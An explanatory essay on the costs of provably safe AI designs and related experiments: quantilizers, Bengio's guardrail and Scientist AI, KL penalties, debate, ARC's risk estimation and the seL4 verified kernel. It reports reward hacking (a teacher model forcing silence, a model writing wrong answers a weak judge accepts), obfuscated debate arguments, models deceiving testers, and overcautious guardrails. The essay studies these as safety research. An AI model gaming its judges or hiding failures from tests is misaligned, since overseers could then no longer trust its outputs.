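Each further gain in quality is smaller than the last and multiplies the permitted risk per choice by ten. If *q* falls to one in a million, the limit is 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. The actual risk is below these upper limits if harmful actions don't rank highly, but a developer who doesn't know which actions are harmful can't assume that.

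Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason may be that small steps can combine into a plan the limit was supposed to prevent. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and a person would take each with a probability of 1 in 100, so the whole plan has a probability of one in a million. If a quantilizer with a *q* of 1 per cent chooses one step at a time, and each harmful step ranks at the top, it will take all three with certainty. Choosing the whole plan at once restores the hundredfold limit, but the agent then selects only from the best 1 per cent of human plans, when it could have improved on every step.

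The limit also applies to rare good actions. If a person would produce a brilliant idea once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with a *q* of 1 per cent produces it at most once in ten million. The best 1 per cent of what people do may be all a customer wants for routine work, but the limit could severely restrict research.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind conclude that weaker optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile. They expect it to reduce performance significantly, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and actions. This is a forecast, and the size of the loss probably depends a great deal on the task.

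A system can easily imitate part of the method by drawing 100 actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best. It can take a harmful action only if it draws one, so the same hundredfold limit applies. Obtaining a distribution of human-like actions that people can trust is harder. Training a single system to quantilize directly is also harder, and someone who helped write a proposal for risk-averse AI called it an open problem in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter.

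### The Bayesian oracle

Both designs change how the agent chooses. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead leaves the agent as it is and places a guardrail between it and the world. The guardrail estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

Several theories may fit the evidence but disagree about the danger. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the one who is right may lose. If the committee always follows the member who predicts the most danger, it can't underestimate the danger, but one alarmist can block every action. The guardrail therefore considers only theories that are plausible enough.

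The method ranks the theories by their probability given the evidence. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. It then finds the action's highest probability of harm under any of the remaining theories and compares it with a threshold.

The theorem requires α to be less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's estimate is never lower than the true probability of harm for any action. If 1,024 theories are equally likely at the start and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below about 0.00005. The theorem assumes that one of the theories is exactly right and that the guardrail can calculate their probabilities exactly. The guardrail also needs data that contain information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave constructing such data to future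 work.

This protection leads to false alarms. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent. The first two predict a 0.1 per cent chance of serious harm from a new medical treatment, and the third predicts 50 per cent. The probability-weighted average is about 1.1 per cent. If the threshold is 5 per cent and α is 0.01, the guardrail keeps the third theory and blocks the treatment. If the third theory is wrong, patients lose a useful treatment. The mistake may be permanent, because the agent never sees what the treatment would have done.

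Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among a machine's ten options, whose rewards depended on a hidden pattern. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. Each episode had up to 25 choices, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that used the average prediction of all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The settings covered by the theorem were too cautious to be useful in this simulation.

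At high values of α, the guardrail also overestimated harm much more often than the theorem requires. This makes it look safer than it was, because the overestimates came mostly from the less dangerous actions. It usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems. They know of no limit on how much useful activity the guardrail would block, and suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. They also ask how to prevent an agent from finding actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe.

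### Scientist AI

Bengio and co-authors developed this line of work into a proposal for a *Scientist AI*, which would predict and explain without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents it as an alternative to the agents that leading companies are building. One intended use is research into how to build smarter AI safely. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the design.

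*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) makes the mathematical case. It describes a predictor that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The training data present the results of measurements, computations and proofs as facts. They present most other text as a record of what someone said, when and where, and the predictor has to judge whether the claim is true. If people in the data often flatter one another, the predictor should learn that they do this without imitating them.

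The second requirement is *consequence invariance*. Training rewards the predictor only for how well it accounts for a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone uses a prediction. This gives the predictor no incentive to become accurate by changing the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates such influence with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses on purpose.

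The predictor also acts as its own guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a list of steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would. Before releasing that number, the system estimates the probability of harm if it answers and if it doesn't. The predicted risk from answering is 30 per cent, so the system withholds the prediction.

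The theorem limits the probability that training will produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail. To cause a disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If it needed 50 particular errors, and an untrained tendency produced each one independently with probability 1 in 10, the chance of all 50 would be 10⁻⁵⁰. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing pushes the predictor towards that rare combination, because training doesn't reward it for the consequences of its predictions.

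The argument's weak point is that the errors may not be independent. A single flaw, such as a mistaken idea about what counts as harm, could produce all 50. The theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are rare, and Bengio and colleagues support this assumption with further arguments. They have specified what the sorting of facts and claims must achieve but have not supplied a complete algorithm for it.

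The guarantee covers less than the 2024 guardrail's in one respect. It measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the available data, which may differ from the true probabilities. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is poisonous, an honest predictor will give a low probability of harm, and the guardrail will let the chemical through. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes from the guarantee, along with deliberate misuse. But a guardrail that uses overall probabilities would raise fewer false alarms than one that uses the most alarming plausible theory.

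LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the predictor accurate also makes it safe. That may be true of a predictor on its own, but it doesn't make Scientist AI competitive. Bengio and colleagues note that competitive predictions depend on separate assumptions about how well a real system can approximate the ideal.

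Consequence invariance also rules out training a system by rewarding it for the results it achieves in the world, a method that Scientist AI's rivals can use to build agents. A customer who wants an agent to carry out a project would need additional software around the predictor, and the theorem doesn't establish that the combined system is safe. LawZero is working on such extensions. Answering a question also takes at least three predictions, one for the answer and two for the guardrail. If all three take the same amount of compute, the guardrail triples the compute needed to run the predictor.

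LawZero's immediate plan avoids direct competition. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the team wants to build a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models, and may eventually produce an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. The team would be happy if other companies' models became so safe that nobody needed its product. The predictor doesn't have to match an agent's abilities to serve as a guardrail, but it does have to recognise dangerous actions by a system that may be more capable than it is, without blocking so many harmless ones that customers switch it off.

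Whether it can do this is unknown. The research listed on LawZero's website doesn't include a test of a working Scientist AI. The experimental paper there instead shows that existing language models can detect and locate artificial disturbances in their own internal activity. The 2026 safety case proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

### Agreeing on what people want

All these designs need information from people about what to do or avoid. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much communication that takes. Nayebi's model has *N* participants, both people and AI systems, and *M* objectives, such as honesty and privacy. The participants exchange messages until their estimates of how well each objective is met differ by at most ε. All participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

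Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of communication needs at least on the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits, where *M* is the number of objectives, *N* is the number of participants and ε is the tolerance. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to the square of the number of participants. If the unspecified constant is 1, then 100 objectives, ten participants and a tolerance of 1 per cent require about 66,000 bits, or roughly eight kilobytes. With 1,000 participants, the minimum is about 83 megabytes, and neither amount would stop a company from building a product.

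For a narrower class of methods, in which each message changes beliefs only gradually and the participants first reconcile their initial assumptions, the minimum also grows in proportion to the number of possible situations. Even the room with 100 light switches has far too many situations for an agreement to cover each one separately. Nayebi also describes a method that reaches agreement with any chosen probability short of certainty, but the proven upper limit on the number of messages is enormous. In the example with ten participants, with a 1 per cent chance of failure, that limit is at least on the order of 10²¹, even if there are very few possible situations.

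These limits apply to any attempt to reach this kind of agreement, not only to provably safe designs. Nayebi relates the model to how companies already train language models on human judgements. Developers who make no attempt at alignment, or who settle for rough agreement on a few common situations, avoid the difficulty. A developer who wants a proof can settle for rough agreement only if the guarantee allows for it. Nayebi recommends that people agree on a short list of objectives and concentrate on situations where mistakes would be dangerous. A safe agent could also avoid some of the difficulty by asking for help in the remaining situations, as Kosoy's does.

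### Comparing the prices

A faster computer wouldn't remove the drawbacks of the three safety rules, but experience reduces some of them. An agent needs its mentor most at the beginning and less often later, so a company that uses many copies of the same agent might divide the expense among them, if the copies can share what they learn. The quantilizer doesn't need a mentor's time once it has its distribution, but it gives up the same share of the best actions on its thousandth decision as on its first. The guardrail's false alarms should become less common as evidence rules out wrong theories. That evidence must come from sources other than the blocked actions, such as simulations or other people's experience.

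The designs also differ in how easily a developer can predict their drawbacks. For a quantilizer, the developer can choose *q*, compare the results with those of an unrestricted agent on harmless tasks, and decide whether the loss is acceptable. Kosoy's limit on the number of questions is explicit but far too loose for planning, and Cohen and Hutter don't provide one. For the Bayesian guardrail, nobody has proved a limit on how many useful actions it would block. It is the easiest of the three to add to an existing agent, but a developer would have to test how much ability the agent loses.

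The mentor, the trusted distribution and the evidence about harm all tie these designs to what people have already done or learned. The designs are therefore most likely to compete in work that people already do well, such as routine office tasks. They are at their greatest disadvantage in research and invention, where the most valuable action may be something nobody has tried.

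## Experiments: theory applied to systems built by other methods

A safe design that can't compete could still improve the AI that companies do build. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy describes three routes from theory to practice:

- Mathematicians develop a theory of *deep learning*, the training of large neural networks, and join it to the theory of agents. They can then prove facts about the networks in use, or at least argue from well-supported conjectures.
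- Researchers invent new learning algorithms that they understand from the start.
- Researchers make a rigorous case that a simple, idealised algorithm is aligned. Engineers then build a more powerful system by analogy, though they can't prove anything about that system directly.

New algorithms with guarantees are still mostly a hope. *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes finding guarantees for agents that can run on the largest computers in use, perhaps with one of the languages Kosoy proposed for a frugal universal prior. The institute counts this as a new question. Researchers have done more with approximations, analogies and theories about existing training methods, and have tested several of these on working systems.

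### A working approximation of AIXI

AIXI predicts by weighing every possible program and plans by looking ahead through every sequence of actions and responses. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2009) replaced both procedures with methods an ordinary computer can run.

Their agent predicts using *context tree weighting*, which considers only hypotheses in which the next bit of experience depends on a limited number of recent bits. One hypothesis might be that only the last bit matters, and another that the last three matter whenever the last one is a 1. Simpler hypotheses get more weight, as in AIXI. The method calculates the exact weighted average of all these hypotheses without going through them one at a time. In most of the tests, the agent could look back 96 bits. A complete tree of that depth would have 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) branches, but the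 agent stores only those it has encountered.

The agent plans with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates possible futures, tries the more promising actions more often, and averages the results. One test was a maze with four actions and 16 possible observations. Even ignoring rewards, eight turns can go in about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ ways, but the agent simulated only 500 futures for each decision while it was learning.

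Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small games whose rules it had to learn by playing. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Finding the gold earns 10 points and finding the tiger loses 100. The agent can also give up a point to listen, which indicates the right door 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average, but opening one after two matching results gains 6.7. The agent came close to the best possible score after 25,000 turns, with about 11 seconds of search per decision.

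The agent came close to the best possible score in eight of the nine games, though it needed five million turns to do so in a three-card version of poker. It did at least as well as two other learning algorithms wherever Veness and colleagues compared them. The ninth game was a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

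Some of the theory behind AIXI carries over to the approximate agent in a weaker form. Hutter had proved that AIXI's total squared prediction error over its lifetime is at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for its environment. If that program is 20 bits long, the total is at most about 14, however long AIXI runs. If one of the approximate agent's trees describes the environment, the total squared error in its estimates of future reward grows only with the logarithm of its lifetime, so the average error falls towards zero.

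The argument that the agent eventually acts almost optimally applies only to environments without traps. Veness and colleagues also concede that this argument isn't completely rigorous, because the agent uses a larger set of hypotheses than the theorem covers.

The agent also lacked AIXI's way of exploring, because calculating when an experiment is worthwhile took too much computation. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random while learning, at first between 90 and 99.99 per cent of the time. Random actions do no lasting harm in these games, but they would in a world with traps.

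Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. Commercial AI systems now handle both, so this agent does not compete with them. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extends the prediction method so that designers can supply background knowledge more easily. The work shows that AIXI can guide the design of a practical agent.

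### Q-learning and design by analogy

Kosoy's example of design by analogy is *Q-learning*, a method for learning from rewards. The learner keeps a table that estimates the future reward from taking each action in each state. After each action, it moves that action's estimate for the state it was in part of the way towards the reward it just received plus a slightly discounted estimate of the future reward it can get from the next state.

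Suppose the current number is 5, the reward is 1, the best estimate for the next state is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the learner moves the number a tenth of the way to the target, it becomes 5.5.

Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the correct values in a Markov decision process if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and makes its corrections gradually smaller. A learner cannot keep trying every action in every state if some actions are irreversible, so even the original theorem does not cover a world with traps.

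A table is no use for a video game in which every possible picture is a separate state. *Deep Q-learning* replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the numbers from the picture. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind reported that such a system achieved at least 75 per cent of a professional human tester's score in more than half of 49 Atari games. The convergence proof does not apply to deep Q-learning, because correcting one estimate in a network also changes other estimates.

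A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a network has a single adjustable number, *w*, and estimates the value of one state as *w* and the value of the next as 2*w*. There is no reward, so both values should be zero. If *w* starts at 1, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and moving a tenth of the way there raises *w* to 1.08. That also raises the estimate for the second state, so the next target is higher. After 100 of these corrections, *w* is about 2,200.

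A table would avoid this, because correcting its first entry leaves the second unchanged. Training on the second state would also bring *w* back down, but a system that learns from stored experience may train on one state far more often than another. DeepMind's researchers made such runaway errors less likely by replaying stored experience in random order and calculating targets from an older copy of the network, but neither measure restores the proof.

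Deep Q-learning shows that an algorithm can be very useful without the guarantee of the theorem that inspired it. But a failure to learn is easy to notice, because the score drops, and engineers can then adjust the system and run it again, whereas a safety failure may be rare, hidden or irreversible. Suppose engineers built a neural network that, like Kosoy's delegative agent, asks for help before doing anything an adviser might avoid. Kosoy's agent is safe because its list of hypotheses includes the truth. The network would have no such list, and it might be confidently wrong the first time it needed to ask for help. The engineers would get a promising design from the analogy and a set of conditions to check from the proof, but passing ordinary tests would not establish that the network had the original agent's safety property.

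### A flaw in a common training penalty

Theorists can also look for faults in methods that companies already use. Developers usually train a language model to predict text, which produces a *base model*, and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers. The reward scores are imperfect, so a model trained too hard to maximise them may behave badly. Developers therefore add a penalty for departing from the base model's behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this penalty becomes unreliable for advanced systems, because the base model is only an imitation of the people whose behaviour the developers trust.

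The penalty depends on the *KL divergence*, which measures how much evidence an observer would get, on average, that a behaviour came from the new model and not the base model. If the new model always does something that the base model does with probability *p*, the divergence is ln(1/*p*), measured in nats. A budget of 10 nats therefore lets the new model always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 times. With 20 nats, that figure is once in 485 million.

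If the base model behaved exactly like a trusted person, anything the person would never do would remain impossible, because doing it would make the divergence infinite. But an imitator can't rule out behaviour so confidently. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an argument like the one about twin worlds in Cohen and Hutter's theorem about pessimism. For every hypothesis about how the person acts, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event and then predicts that the person will do whatever earns the most reward, so data from before the event can't distinguish the two.

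If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, an ideal Bayesian imitator gives the second hypothesis about a billionth as much weight as the first. The reward-seeking agent can wait for the event and then adopt the second behaviour, for a total penalty of about 21 nats however long it continues. Collecting more data from the trusted person hardly helps, because some simple event will always be new. The theorem applies even if the people in the data would never behave that way.

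Cohen and colleagues then tested the idea on Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a teacher and another a student. The teacher's reward was an automatic classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, because the usual penalty was either too weak to constrain it or too strong for it to learn anything.

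The teacher learned to say nothing, because a silent student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, so a conversation of empty messages yields steady reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it at the start to establish the silence and then almost none to continue. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards. With 10 nats, it couldn't force complete silence but used nearly all its budget trying. Making the conversations longer without raising the budget did not make empty messages rarer.

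The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare the transcripts. It rated the base model above the 20-nat teacher 88.7 per cent of the time and above the 10-nat teacher 84.7 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a polite student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher departed from human behaviour by more than 10 nats while staying within its budget.

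The experiment supports most of the argument. The base model left room for simple behaviour that people would avoid, and the training exploited this. But the experiment did not test one step of the theorem, in which behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward is simple because a short program can search for it. Silence is simple for other reasons. The researchers also did only seven training runs, and discarded one because the teacher had learned too little. The result was rude but harmless, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

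The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. Suppose one model predicts that the person will go left 60 per cent of the time and right 40 per cent, and another predicts 30 and 70 per cent. The imitator goes left 30 per cent of the time, goes right 40 per cent, and asks for help the remaining 30 per cent. If one of the plausible models is correct, a KL limit measured against this imitator is at least as strict as one measured against the person.

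The theory has identified a weakness in a competitive method but has not yet supplied a competitive replacement. The proposed imitator has the drawbacks of the other cautious designs. Its requests for help become rarer but have no proven limit, and staying close to human behaviour may hold back a system that could otherwise surpass people. Nobody has found a practical way to compute it. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several models, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

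### Debate as a mathematical game

If an AI's work is too difficult for people to check, developers can't reliably reward it for being right. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed *debate*, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that makes a large change to some software and a second AI that looks for faults. The second AI claims that one function gives the wrong result. The first AI defends the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, and the judge can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

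Irving and co-authors described debate in terms of complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem needs. Suppose one debater claims to know the result of a calculation with a million steps. It states the halfway result, and its opponent chooses the half that contains a mistake. They repeat this with the chosen half. After 20 rounds, the judge has only one step to check.

Debate works if the opponent can always find the mistake. But a dishonest debater may be able to make an argument whose mistake neither debater can find, which is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime. The opponent can quickly run a test that shows it isn't, but finding its factors would take far too long. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these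 claims must be false, but neither debater can tell which. Researchers have also seen such arguments in practice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had earlier avoided this by requiring debaters to write out their whole argument, which gives up much of debate's efficiency. In *prover-estimator debate*, the prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, only has to give the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They go on to debate that claim, and the human judge settles only the last claim.

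In the prime number example, Bob doesn't have to find the factor. If one of ten ranges contains it, he can give each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice can't say where he is wrong, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a true claim, Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the factor again in the next round, the error falls to one point. Alice's reward is proportional to these errors, so she gains very little by hiding the factor.

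Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can avoid losing on average to a dishonest Alice with comparable computing power. An honest Alice can also win, but only if she knows the answers to her smaller claims and her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each smaller claim's truth with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we conclude that it works because most studies say so. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to undo that majority, which makes the argument 4-stable. An argument that needs all ten of its smaller claims to be true is more fragile. If each claim is false 5 per cent of the time, and no two are ever false at once, the conclusion fails half the time, so ρ is 10.

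If an honest argument is too fragile, Alice may lose even though she is right. The protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a dishonest one, so it rejects both. This makes debate less useful but not less safe.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as debates get deeper. An honest Alice's expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the depth of the debate, compared with a final-round reward of up to 1. At a depth of 5, this minimum is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4 and one millionth if ρ is 10. Bob has to be precise enough for such small differences to show. Suppose that ρ is 4, that Alice divides each claim into five and that the constant the theorem leaves unspecified is 1. The proof then gives Bob about 7 × 10¹³ calls to Alice's strategy for each bit of the question. This is an upper limit, and a trained Bob might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't establish that debate needs only a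 practical amount of computation.

An earlier version of the proof was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three people who are now co-authors found and corrected the mistake, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. A proof is worth more than an informal argument partly because other people can find errors like this one, though only if they check it.

Even a correct theorem describes only an *equilibrium*, a state in which neither debater can do much better by changing strategy. UK AISI points out that the guarantee applies only if training gets close enough to that state, and asks whether learning theory could detect when it has. The theorem also allows a small proportion of wrong answers, which could be unacceptable where a single mistake causes great harm.

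### Debate between real models

Experimenters usually test simpler forms of debate, with a few speeches and a language model as the judge. Earlier trials gave mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and helped less when the judge had the same information.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the harder case, in which the judge can see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the solution was right. For comparison, the same judge also evaluated solutions that the proposer defended without a critic. The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 for how well the judge identifies both right and wrong solutions.

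| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes were too small to distinguish from chance. In the other three cases, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising mistakes and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two cases without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Because it rests on only five pairs of models, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

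Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the mathematical model, debate is powerful because it repeatedly narrows the disagreement, so these experiments support asking a second model for criticism more than they support the theory of debate.

People may make better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models. The debates concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries that take specialist knowledge to judge. The people corrected their judgements, but the weaker models did not. People who started with low confidence gained the most. The result is consistent with the gains that Elasky and colleagues found on code and puzzles, where a judge has more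 opportunity to check an argument for itself. But it suggests that developers can't assume an AI judge will respond to debate as a person does.

Those trials tested how well a judge evaluates finished work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one set of runs, the model earned reward whenever the judge accepted its answer. In another, the same model also played a critic, which earned reward whenever the judge rejected the answer. The researchers measured progress using the correct answers, which the judge never saw.

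Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

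Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated points. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it in some way. They also describe a recent experiment by Wells and co-authors in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

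The theorem doesn't cover this failure, because it treats the judge's answers to the smallest questions as correct by definition. The experiment borrowed the idea of an adversarial critic from the mathematics without its guarantee, and the researchers found the word limit that made the critic work by trial and error. Debate also slowed training, because they cut the learning rate to a quarter and used half of each batch for the critic. That overhead is modest compared with that of most provably safe designs, and in this experiment debate produced a slightly better model.

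### Estimating what a network will do

Testing can't easily reveal a very rare failure. If a model behaves well in a million random tests, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than about three times in a million. At that rate, it could still fail about 3,000 times in a billion uses. Testing would be even less reliable if the model were deliberately deceptive, because it might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

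The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, is trying to estimate such risks from the network's internal structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, describes the central idea as the *Matching Sampling Principle*. In its average-case form, the principle holds that for any network architecture and any chosen precision, there is a "mechanistic" estimator that performs at least as well as sampling on random networks with that architecture. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Halving its typical error requires four times as many samples.

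ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The account illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.2, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers are similar to the checked ones.

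A mechanistic estimator assumes that the scores balance out and that one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It counts only the surplus of 20 that it has found, and estimates 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. This is much closer to the truth because the scores balance almost perfectly. The method gives a reasoned estimate rather than a proof, since the result could have been very bad if the assumption of balance had been wrong.

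The most developed example is an algorithm for the *multilayer perceptron*, a basic type of neural network. It uses the weights to estimate the network's average output when the inputs follow a bell curve. It starts with numbers that summarise the inputs, such as their mean and variance, and calculates the corresponding numbers for each layer in turn. Using more of these numbers usually makes the estimate more precise. According to the account, the algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach the same error, averaged over networks with random weights.

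A safety test would need an estimator that does much better than sampling, because measuring a failure that happens once in a billion runs takes billions of samples. The researcher writes that ARC's estimators often do far better than sampling, but reports no result for a large language model. Trained networks also have structure that random weights lack, and this structure can make the estimator's assumptions false.

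ARC plans to watch the network during training, record the structure as it appears and give it to the estimator as advice. Watching may be essential, because most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a finished program so thoroughly that nobody can learn how it works by reading it. Developers would then use the improved estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophe and train the network to reduce it. ARC hopes the alignment tax would be manageable, but can't measure it until the estimator exists.

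This is the most direct attempt at Kosoy's route through a theory of deep learning. An important advantage over new safe designs is that it would apply to the networks companies already build, so the safe system would not have to overtake them. But the researcher acknowledges that ARC has spent little time on realistic inputs or on defining what the network should be aligned to. ARC also doesn't yet have any non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to turn a network's structure into advice, and the researcher writes that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

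## The record of verified software, and plans to extend it to AI

Engineers have proved some ordinary programs correct, and those programs have competed with unproven ones for years. This is the closest thing to a market test of provably safe design, since nobody can yet prove much about a large neural network. *Formal verification* means proving that a program does what its specification requires. A proof is *machine-checked* when a program called a proof checker has confirmed every step.

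### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. A *microkernel* keeps this privileged part as small as possible and runs everything else, including device drivers, as ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described what they believed was the first complete proof that a general-purpose kernel follows its specification. If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 never crashes, never enters an infinite loop, and never misbehaves because a program sends it a malformed request.

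The seL4 kernel consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 of the lines of C, an average of about 27 lines of proof for each line covered.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took about 20, including nine on reusable tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues estimated that another team could build and verify a similar kernel in eight person-years, while a standard cost model predicted four without the proof. Compared with that prediction, the verified kernel took about 450 per cent more effort the first time and would take 100 per cent more the second. The proof looks cheaper to customers who already pay for assurance. At the industry's rule of thumb of $10,000 a line, conventional certification to a high security standard would have cost $87 million, and Klein and colleagues argue that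 it provides far less assurance than the proof.

seL4 runs almost as fast as its rival OKL4. Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages through the kernel, so speed is usually measured by the time one message takes. A message took 224 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on OKL4, a difference of 9 per cent. OKL4 relied on hand-written assembly code to reach 206, and needed 756 cycles without it. The seL4 team had not yet verified the fast route through its code when it took this measurement, but Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that it did so later. seL4's speed is a great improvement on the 1970s, when researchers at UCLA had to simplify a kernel so much for the sake of a proof that it became about ten times slower.

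Verification also exposed 144 faults in the C code that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and work on a version for other processors had exposed 16 before the team began to verify the code in earnest. Many of the 144 had simple causes, such as typing errors, but could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

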